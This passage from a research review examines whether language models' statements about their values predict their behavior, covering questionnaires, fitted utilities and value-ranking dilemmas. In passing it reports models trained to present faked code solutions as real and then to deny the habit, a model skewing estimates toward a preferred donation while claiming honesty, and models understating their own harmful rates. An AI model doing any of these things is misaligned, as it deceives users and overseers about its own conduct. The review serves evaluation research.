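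A narrower version of the reply is still possible. Contreras changed what the questions were about but kept the rating scale, so the problem may lie in asking models to rate themselves. The questionnaire also included short scenarios with four possible responses, written to cover the same habits as the direct questions. If both kinds of question measured the same tendencies, they should have ranked the models similarly, but the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.067. Campbell and Fiske's standard requires different methods of measuring the same tendency to agree, and the self-ratings fail it even when compared with other questionnaire items rather than behavior.

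This result doesn't show which of the two formats is better, or whether either predicts what a model does for a user. Contreras recommends the questionnaire for studying how training shapes the way models describe themselves, and advises against using it to choose a model or certify that it is safe.

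## When do a model's statements about itself predict its behavior?

Most of the questionnaires that failed to predict models' behavior asked about general traits or habits. A researcher might learn more by asking a model about the exact thing it is about to do. Kocielnik and colleagues tried this with 11 models. The answers predicted the models' behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, but for most models this was true only while the answers were still in the conversation.

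### Questions about one specific act

The psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991) explains voluntary acts by the intention to perform them. Intention depends on the person's attitude (whether the act seems good), the subjective norm (whether other people seem to expect it) and perceived behavioral control (whether the person feels able to do it). Questions in this tradition specify the target, action, context and time. To predict whether a man will go running, a psychologist would ask whether he intends to run in the park on Saturday morning, rather than whether he is energetic.

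People's stated intentions predict their behavior better than their broad traits do. In the reviews of human studies that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely exceed 0.20. An energetic man who is asked whether he will exercise on Saturday can take into account a bad knee or expected guests, which a description of his character would leave out. But his answer is little help in predicting whether he takes the stairs at work. A model's correct forecast of one of its own acts is therefore only a small part of the evidence that it holds a value.

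### Four tasks and two kinds of question

The researchers wrote specific questions about four tasks, and each set concerned one of two strategies. For the card game, the model rated statements such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" from 1 to 7.

| Task | What the model does | Strategies in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds; a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Avoiding losses, or seeking gains |
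| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, then judges each again after the user suggests the opposite answer | Judging independently, or deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty about confidence | Answers 30 general-knowledge questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on seeing its answer | Reporting calibrated confidence, or keeping confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under labels such as "Black" and "White" | Categorizing without bias, or quickly and intuitively |

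For comparison, the models also answered the 44 Big Five statements. They did each task either in the same conversation, with their answers in view, or in a separate one. The researchers didn't tell them to act as they had said they would. To get varied responses from each model, the researchers either changed its settings (the randomness of its output, a random seed and a short general instruction) or assigned it one of 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower. They then checked whether each model's behavior fit a strategy better when the model endorsed that strategy more strongly.

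The table shows the results when only the settings varied. A high number in the last two columns means that the model's answers or behavior were similar in both arrangements.

| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
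| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, which involve voluntary choices. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Its best average correlation on those tasks was 0.07, and only three of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce.

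This comparison is less decisive than it looks because, when only the settings varied, the small changes in a model's Big Five scores were almost pure noise. Matched runs in the two arrangements correlated at 0.10 or less. The personas give a fairer test because they made openness scores much more reproducible, with a correlation of 0.61. Even then, openness correlated with behavior within one conversation at only −0.08 to 0.21, depending on the task.

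The specific questions also had a scoring advantage, because each set named a strategy and the researchers scored behavior by its fit to that same strategy. Suppose a model rates independent judgment at 6 and deferring at 3, and keeps to its own answer in 90 percent of the dilemmas, whichever strategy the questions named. Its behavior fits the strategy it prefers 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Across all its runs, the correlation between ratings and fit will be close to 1, even if small changes in its ratings never predict small changes in its behavior. If it had preferred deferring but behaved the same way, the correlation would be close to −1. On every task but the card game, the results fall into two clusters, one for each strategy. The correlations therefore mainly show whether a model endorses the strategy it follows, which is close to a single yes or no for each model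 and task.

This helps explain why individual models differ so much. For honesty, the correlation was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 64 correlations available for the three voluntary tasks, 33 were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative.

Kocielnik and colleagues also ran a check that avoids this problem. They tested whether a model followed a strategy more under the settings where it favored that strategy more strongly. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game and fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check doesn't work for honesty, because a model can report calibrated confidence and also keep it stable. So the card game, which at first had the weakest result of the three, provides the best evidence that a stronger stated intention goes with more of the behavior.

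### A negative correlation counted as a success

Kocielnik and colleagues included implicit bias as a control. The Theory of Planned Behavior covers only acts under voluntary control, so intentions shouldn't predict automatic associations. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.59, meaning that the models' behavior fit the strategies they endorsed worse than the ones they didn't. The researchers count this as agreement with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Of the 41 significant correlations they count as consistent with the theory, eight are negative ones from this task.

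But the cited human studies usually find a weak positive correlation, between 0.15 and 0.25, and only occasionally a negative one. A correlation near zero would also have fit the theory, since the behavior is involuntary, and a weak positive one would have matched most people. The finding can't support the theory if almost no result would have counted against it.

The negative correlation could also have a simpler explanation. The models gave much the same stereotyped answers whichever strategy the questions named. If they also endorsed unbiased categorization more than intuitive categorization, the scoring would produce a negative correlation even if no model overcompensated. Further analyses fit this explanation. Models that expressed stronger intentions to be unbiased were hardly more biased than the others, and the check on stronger and weaker endorsement gave a correlation of only 0.16.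 This leaves a simple mismatch, in which models say they will categorize without bias but still give stereotyped answers.

### Priming and shared causes

A model's answers about itself can change its later behavior if they are still in the conversation, an effect psychologists call priming. Answers and behavior may also agree because something produced by training shapes both. Putting the task in a separate conversation removes the priming, so if the correlation disappears there, it came from priming. A correlation that remains needs another explanation.

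Priming clearly affected sycophancy. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave in to the user 55 percent of the time. That fell to 43 percent after questions about deferring, and to almost zero after questions about independent judgment. A firm that asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same chat would miss almost all the sycophancy its customers will encounter. Even the Big Five statements, which mention neither independence nor deference, lowered the rate to 17 percent. They also raised the average number of cards turned over from about 9 to 13.

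Honesty is the best candidate for a shared cause of statements and behavior, but a few models account for most of the result. On honesty, when statements and behavior were measured in separate conversations, three models had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven had 0.15 or less. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had clearly positive correlations. The same-conversation results did not reliably predict which models would, since Llama's correlation rose from 0.38 in the same conversation to 0.66 in separate ones, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. If most models endorse whichever strategy sounds more responsible, a few will match their own statements only because they happen to follow that strategy.

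Personas, which might have given each run a stable identity across conversations, raised the consistency of stated intentions from 0.53 to 0.67. But no model gained a clear link between statements and behavior across conversations, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Song and colleagues' personas likewise changed questionnaire answers without a matching change in replies.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four small open models for a shared cause of their questionnaire answers and their choices in games. A model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and adding a fixed list to them, known as steering, changes what it writes. The researchers steered each model with the same list while it filled in questionnaires and while it played the card game or a similar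 game with balloons. Lists derived from descriptions of adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and the play in none. Lists derived from the model's own bold and cautious choices changed the play in all 16 comparisons but barely affected the answers.

Lists derived from direct instructions to take risks changed both how the model described itself and how it played, but about two thirds of their effect on play disappeared once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers. The researchers could also combine lists to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. Using nine methods, they found no general appetite for risk that governs both statements and choices. This is consistent with the weak correlation across conversations in the card game, but it leaves open whether honesty works differently,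 since a shared cause seemed more likely there.

### Does the statement concern the model that makes it?

A correlation that holds in a separate conversation may still have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, so a model that describes assistants in general will often be right about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 model versions and nine existing evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each model predicted how often it would show the behavior in different situations. In the sycophancy test, for example, it predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each school subject when the user objected. The correlations measure how well each forecast identified the situations where the behavior was more common.

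| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

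Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Once the behavior of other models was known, self-predictions based on a description added nothing detectable, and those based on the exact questions added only a little. Yet there was model-specific behavior to predict. On tests of whether an agent follows its operator's policies, up to 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. First-person questions also made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

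Kocielnik and colleagues did not test whether Claude Haiku 4.5's answers predicted its own handling of confidence better than they predicted other models', so their honesty result may also reflect general knowledge of how assistants behave. If the answers did predict its own behavior better, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause.

### Tendencies that researchers put there

In all these studies, nobody knows independently which values a model has. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a tendency themselves and then checking whether its statements about itself reveal it.

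The easiest way to make a model's statements about itself predict its behavior is to write the value into the prompt. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven models prompts for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The models then completed a values questionnaire and five measures of behavior. The researchers correlated each value with each behavior and compared the pattern with the one found in human studies. The average match ranged from 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness to 0.78 for a charity game, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

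Most of these behavior measures are themselves questionnaires. In one, respondents report how often they did each of 85 everyday things during the past year, and a language model can only make up its answers. The charity game is closer to actual behavior, since the model chooses between keeping 15 shekels and giving them to a partner, but no money is exchanged and the human data come from 46 students. The matching score also ignores the strength of the relationships, so a match could be perfect even if every correlation were twice as strong in models as in people.

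The description of the value stayed in the prompt for every measure, so a model could pass by playing its part consistently. In one variation, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a values questionnaire that a model playing the part had already filled in. The average match for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.68 with the questionnaire and 0.66 with the description, but for three other models the questionnaire match fell below 0.20. So in some models, a page of questionnaire answers is enough to prime the matching behavior.

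Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can change a model's behavior without adding anything to the prompt. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as preferring a gamble to a smaller but certain reward. The examples never described the behavior, yet the models could later describe themselves as risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with smaller open models, asking questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answers fit the training 100 percent of the time for models trained on gambles, over 80 percent for models trained to write insecure code, and between 56 and 72 percent for models trained to coax users into saying a particular word.

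These models had no earlier choices in their context, so priming can't explain their answers. Training on the behavior also changed the models' statements about it, so the two share a cause. Researchers disagree about how the training changed the statements. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as requiring access to the model's own internal workings. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow that the training may simply have taught the models to call themselves risk-seeking as well as to make risk-seeking choices. This disagreement matters little to someone who only wants to forecast behavior.

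Plunkett and colleagues designed a harder test, in which general knowledge could not help. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying an apartment. Each character valued an option by the formula

*value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*

where the *x*s are features such as ceiling height and the *w*s are random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. In separate conversations, the models then chose between new options and reported how much each feature mattered. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which hadn't seen the characters' choices, the figures were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on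 correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

This is good evidence that a model's statements can track how it chooses, even when nobody could have guessed the answer. It also works as a positive control for questions about preferences. But the models reported the weights for the same kind of decision they had practiced. Knowing those weights, such as the importance given to ceiling height, doesn't help predict behavior in an unrelated situation, such as the discovery of a missing ledger.

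Values that arise in ordinary training are probably harder for a model to report than these implanted tendencies, because developers train how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves. The gambling examples did not teach the models to call themselves cautious. Training on self-descriptions can stop a model from reporting a habit at all. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two models that other researchers had given a bad habit and then trained not to admit it. One presented faked solutions to impossible programming problems as real. Neither model ever mentioned its habit when asked directly.

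A tendency a model had from the start may also be harder for it to describe than a recent change. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on that gets models to describe what they have learned. With it, models revealed the two habits in 22 and 26 percent of answers when the habits were new, but in only 8 and 10 percent when the models had them before the add-on's training began. This may be a limitation of the add-on, which was trained to report changes. Many natural tendencies also appear only in certain situations, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a learned behavior less well when it depends on a trigger.

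Some evidence, though, suggests that training can make models' self-reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on reports about the invented characters also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had implanted. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same data. But such training can also change the behavior being predicted. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models improved at predicting the kind of behavior in the records. Their behavior also shifted, however, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before the training.

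A more realistic experiment would start with a finished assistant, including whatever its developer taught it to say about itself. Researchers could fine-tune copies of it, using no text about honesty, to disclose a missing ledger in 50, 70 or 90 percent of jobs. They would then give each copy the honesty questionnaire in a new conversation. If the scores rose with the disclosure rates, the questionnaire would have detected a difference in conduct despite that earlier training.

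## Do values inferred from choices predict other behavior?

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's description of itself can instead make it choose between outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The resulting rankings are orderly and predict the advice the model gives about the things it has ranked, but so far they have predicted almost nothing about how well the model performs.

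### From choices to fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to turn choices into numbers. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking outcome x over outcome y is then

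*P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))*

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model chooses among three results of a conversation about a business plan: the user learns of a fatal flaw, leaves in a good mood, or gets the reply five seconds sooner. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of any two outcomes' summed variances is 1.

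| Choice | Difference between the means | How often the model picks the first outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw or good mood | 1.0 | 84% (observed) |
| Good mood or faster reply | 0.5 | 69% (observed) |
| Fatal flaw or faster reply | 1.5 | 93% (predicted) |

The researcher converts the first two percentages into differences in utility, adds them, and predicts a choice she hasn't seen. If the model picked the fatal flaw over the faster reply only 60 percent of the time, no set of utilities could reproduce all three percentages, and the model wouldn't have a single coherent ranking. Real choices never fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the means and variances that fit best.

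Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, usually asking each question ten times and presenting each pair in both orders. The order matters because the prompt allows no neutral answer. GPT-4o answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, so always answering "A" seems to have been how it expressed indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices better.

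### How orderly the choices are

A coherent chooser avoids cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also treated gambles more consistently, in that the utility of a 50 percent chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing.

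The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve *U = a ln N + b*, where *N* is the number of people saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such a ratio can reflect a slight or a strong prejudice, depending on how strongly the model responds to numbers. On these curves, every tenfold increase in *N* raises the utility by the same amount. If that amount were 0.23, with the variances from the example above, a model would have a ten-to-one exchange rate if it picked the Japanese lives just 59 percent of the time when the numbers were equal. If the amount were 1.5, it would have to pick them 93 percent of the time to have the same exchange rate.

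To check that the utilities didn't depend on superficial features of the questions, Mazeika and colleagues varied five things for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini:

- the language, using translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- capitalization, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the phrasing of the question
- the labels of the options, such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B"
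- the context, by placing the questions after long records of software work

The utilities from each version correlated strongly with one another, though the correlations are shown as heat maps rather than listed as figures. In a separate test that varied the randomness of the output, the correlation was above 0.99. High correlations weren't guaranteed, since utilities can change greatly with the prompt. When a model played the politicians Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at only 0.13.

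But the researchers compared these correlations with those of random rankings, an easy standard to beat. They also found that capable models have similar utilities, and almost any model will prefer falling poverty to an asteroid strike. GPT-4o's Arabic utilities could therefore agree well with its English ones without reflecting anything particular to GPT-4o. A more demanding test would check whether GPT-4o's Arabic utilities agree better with its own English utilities than with another model's English utilities.

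These checks all test whether a model's choices agree with one another. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The result thus extends to a new answer format, but the model still only names an outcome it prefers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the share was 37 percent. The researchers then trained that model to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly's choices rose from 73 to 91 percent, while the share of open answers that matched its highest utility fell to 30 percent.

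### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences predict what it does for a user. They selected 72 entities that someone might donate to and asked five unnamed leading models which they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. They used the answers to calculate Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. When the models ranked 36 of the entities directly, their rankings correlated with the Elo order at 0.91 to 0.92.

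The researchers then observed other behavior in separate conversations, so the earlier answers couldn't prime it.

| Behavior | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice about an entity | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when right answers earn the entity a donation | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant relation in two |

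The first result is the strongest but also the least surprising, because asking which of two entities a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support. The answers to these two questions agree even more closely than the two measures of preference do. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own preferences. Still, people ask chatbots where to donate, and the preferences accurately predict the advice they will get. The correlations don't show whether each model follows its own ranking or one that all models share.

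Refusals differ more from the original question, because a model's preference predicts whether it helps at all rather than which name it gives. Refusals were especially common when the model had a low preference for both entities. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 51 to 61 percent of refusals for their least-preferred quarter of the entities, compared with 96 to 99 percent for their most-preferred quarter. The preferences may predict refusals without causing them, though, because controversy about an entity could make a model both rank it low and avoid advising on it.

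The reading questions came from BoolQ, a benchmark in which a model answers yes or no about a passage. The user told the model that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. In two models, preference for the entity correlated with accuracy at 0.55 and 0.64, but Slama and colleagues report that the accuracy differences were under one percentage point. They averaged accuracy over thousands of questions for each entity, so even tiny differences could put the entities in a consistent order and produce correlations this high. A user would hardly notice such small differences. In the third model, the correlation was negative, and on complex agentic tasks preferences had no detectable effect in any model.

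### Preferred outcomes as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman designed a harder test of whether fitted utilities guide behavior. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and enacting government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model in every domain.

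Some of this accuracy comes from a simple preference for saving more lives. In three of the domains, the outcomes differed in how many lives they saved, from one to as many as 1,000. For any given group, utility almost always rose with the number saved, so always guessing the larger number would probably have predicted many of the choices too. Accuracy was still 92.1 percent for the policies, which contained no such numbers, but the models ranked the policies similarly. At least five of the seven models had a nationwide abortion ban among their three least-preferred policies.

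The researchers then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges chose the model's text as the best. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges, who saw only the task and the two texts, picked the better one or declared a tie. The table shows how often the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won, excluding ties.

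| Versions compared | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-utility reward against low-utility reward | 51.2% |
| Plea for the best possible effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the reward against no stated reward | 40.5% |

The high-utility reward had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but that alone is weak evidence against a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, which left about 138 decisive comparisons per combination. After correction for 28 tests, the high-utility reward would have had to win roughly 63 percent of those to show a reliable advantage. The win rate pooled across all combinations is more informative, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. Any average advantage is therefore small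 compared with the effect of asking for more effort.

Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several other explanations. The rewards weren't simply too similar, because pairs with a larger difference in utility didn't produce a clearer advantage. The models weren't already writing as well as they could, because the plea for effort improved their texts. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. In a programming test, models solved 57.7 percent of problems for a high-utility reward, 59.5 percent for a low-utility one and 57.3 percent for none.

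### Does a value have to motivate effort?

A person can hold a value that doesn't make her work harder for a reward. A translator may care more about elephants than cockroaches, yet translate a contract equally well whichever animal the client promises to save, because she is careful with all her work. Her preference would show when she chooses a charity or advises a friend. On this view, a utility fitted to a model's choices could reflect a real value even though offering the preferred outcome doesn't improve the model's work.

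The comparison with the translator has a weakness, because the models could have taken more care. A plea for effort improved their texts, while the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't. But the plea may have worked simply because it was an instruction. Essays written after it were about 17 words longer and used more unusual words, as one might expect from a model told to produce something impressive. Such an instruction changes how the model understands the task, whether or not it wants anything.

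The experiment is evidence mainly against treating fitted utilities as desires, meaning outcomes a model would work to bring about. It is much weaker evidence against using them to predict advice, where Slama and colleagues found close agreement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the concern is that a model secretly works toward its own ends, but a charity that a model ranks low still has reason to object if the model steers donors away from it.

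The models may also have doubted the offer. Few people would believe that the sponsor of an essay contest could enact a two-trillion-dollar climate program. For someone who weighs the consequences, the benefit of working harder is roughly

*increase in the chance of winning × chance that the sponsor pays × utility of the outcome*

A model that treats the second factor as close to zero has almost no reason to write better, even for an outcome it strongly prefers. The drop in quality for harmful causes shows that models don't ignore the sponsor's offer altogether. But the drop could occur even if they don't believe the offer, because safety training may make them write less whenever a prompt mentions something harmful.

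Researchers can try to measure belief and preference separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model both how likely each possible state of the world is and which decision it would make. They then calculate how heavily the model must weigh different errors for its decisions to make sense. In the writing competition, a researcher could ask in a separate conversation how likely the sponsor is to pay, then check whether preferred rewards work better on models that give higher probabilities.

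Doubt can't be the whole explanation, though, because models do respond to equally unverifiable offers in another setting. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version reversed the rule. Most models gave different estimates under the two rules. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.

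The giraffe question differs from the essay competition in two ways that could explain the different results. It specifies exactly which answers produce the good donation, whereas a better essay only improves the model's chances against unknown rivals. Its two causes also differ more, since one is good and the other bad, while both causes in the essay competition save lives. An experiment that offered high- and low-utility rewards for giraffe estimates would distinguish between these explanations.

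Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to a proper test of predictive validity. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked activities they had rated highly, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomize the choice. Because the user asked for a random pick, the second task didn't just repeat the first question in other words. However, the predicted behavior was still a choice between two named activities, as in most preference tests.

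Betley and colleagues' other results are less useful as tests of prediction. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, gave a lower probability that the AI boom would collapse when the user was considering investing in its developer, Anthropic, than in OpenAI. They inferred a preference for Anthropic from this pattern, so the preference can't also count as having predicted it. They don't claim that models pursue such values everywhere. An exploratory experiment did find that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. In that experiment, the work led directly to the preferred outcome, which suggests that effort may depend on utilities when the model can see how its work brings about the outcome.

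### Ranking values through dilemmas

The utilities discussed so far belong to particular outcomes or entities. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures broader values, such as truthfulness, with a scoring procedure called LitmusValues. It uses AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI has been faking test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each dilemma has two possible actions. Claude listed the values that support each action and sorted them into 16 classes drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

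The procedure treats each decision as a contest between values. If a model reports the faked results, truthfulness beats care. The expected share of wins for value *i* against value *j*, on the usual chess scale, is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))*

where *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ* are their Elo ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were 1,090 for truthfulness and 986 for care, so truthfulness should win about 65 percent of their contests.

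Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important. The correlation between the resulting rankings and those from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Two random orders of 16 values typically have a correlation within about 0.26 of zero, so both results are compatible with no relationship. They don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say, but they also give no evidence that asking a model reveals the priorities it shows in the dilemmas.

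The ranking from the dilemmas may not be correct, however, because it depends on what is at stake in them. If protecting privacy usually means refusing to spy on someone, and creativity usually appears as a reason for breaking rules, almost any cautious model will rank privacy high and creativity low. All the leading models that Chiu and colleagues tested ranked privacy first or second. The rankings from the dilemmas were more consistent across settings such as health care and education than the rankings from direct questions were across different wordings, but one model wrote all the dilemmas and assigned all the values. As a check, people rated how well the assigned values supported the actions in 150 dilemmas, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5.

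### Do the rankings forecast harmful behavior?

Chiu and colleagues present their ratings as an early warning system for dangerous behavior, including behavior that doesn't appear in the dilemmas. Their evidence comes from HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for help with harms such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Across 28 models, six of the 16 value ratings correlated significantly with the HarmBench score, where a higher score means a safer model.

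| Value | Rank correlation with HarmBench safety |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

HarmBench is a better criterion than another set of dilemmas would be, because it measures whether a model complies with harmful requests and its topics differ from those used to obtain the ratings. Correlations of this size would be large by the standards of human personality research.

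But the HarmBench scores were already public, so the researchers weren't forecasting them. A forecast would name the values that matter and then predict the scores of models that nobody had yet tested. If it relied on the dilemmas, it might have been wrong. Creativity was the value most strongly associated with power seeking in the dilemmas, where actions that expressed it were 2.89 times as likely as others to involve power seeking. Yet its correlation with HarmBench safety was only −0.11.

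Testing many values also weakens the result. With 28 models, correcting for 16 tests raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.37 to roughly 0.54, and only sustainability passes, barely. Its 95 percent interval is wide, from about −0.77 to −0.22. Six of the 16 values reach the uncorrected threshold. If the tests were independent, fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance, so six might seem too many to dismiss.

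The tests are far from independent, however. When one value gains points, another loses the same number, and each model's 16 ratings average about 1,000. Several values can also support the same action. In a dilemma about another AI's deceptive behavior, for example, reporting the risks accurately counts for truthfulness and professionalism and against care. A single difference between models, such as how readily they break a rule to help someone, could raise the ratings for privacy, respect and truthfulness together and lower the rating for care. The six correlations may therefore amount to a single finding.

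That one difference might be the developer. Three Claude models scored between 84 and 98 on HarmBench, while three models from Mistral (Mistral Small 3 and two Mixtral models) scored between 45 and 52. Developers who train hard against harmful requests may also train their models to be cautious in dilemmas, and that caution alone could explain why the ratings correlate with the scores. If the ratings measure something more, they should also correctly rank models from the same developer. The published figures allow a rough check of this for two of the values.

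| Models | Privacy and HarmBench safety | Truthfulness and HarmBench safety |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Seven from OpenAI | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Five from Google | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Three from Anthropic | −0.5 | −1.0 |

These groups are much too small to show that the relationship disappears among a single developer's models, and truthfulness predicts safety well among OpenAI's. But there is no sign that privacy ratings would help a buyer choose between models from the same developer. A buyer comparing developers might be able to predict safety as well from the developer's name as from the ratings.

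Slama and colleagues point out that even a solid correlation across models wouldn't show that a model's values shape its own behavior. An experiment that changes a model's training can provide stronger evidence. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on right and wrong to the pretraining text of small models. When they added the reflections from the start, the models ranked truthfulness and justice highest in AIRiskDilemmas, instead of learning and creativity. When they added them only near the end of pretraining, the ranking didn't shift. Yet the models given late reflections resisted jailbreaks at least as well as those given early ones, and both resisted them better than models trained without reflections.

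In these small models, resistance to harmful requests could improve while the ranking of values stayed the same, so a developer who used the ratings to monitor resistance would have missed the improvement. Values may still contribute to resistance in other models.

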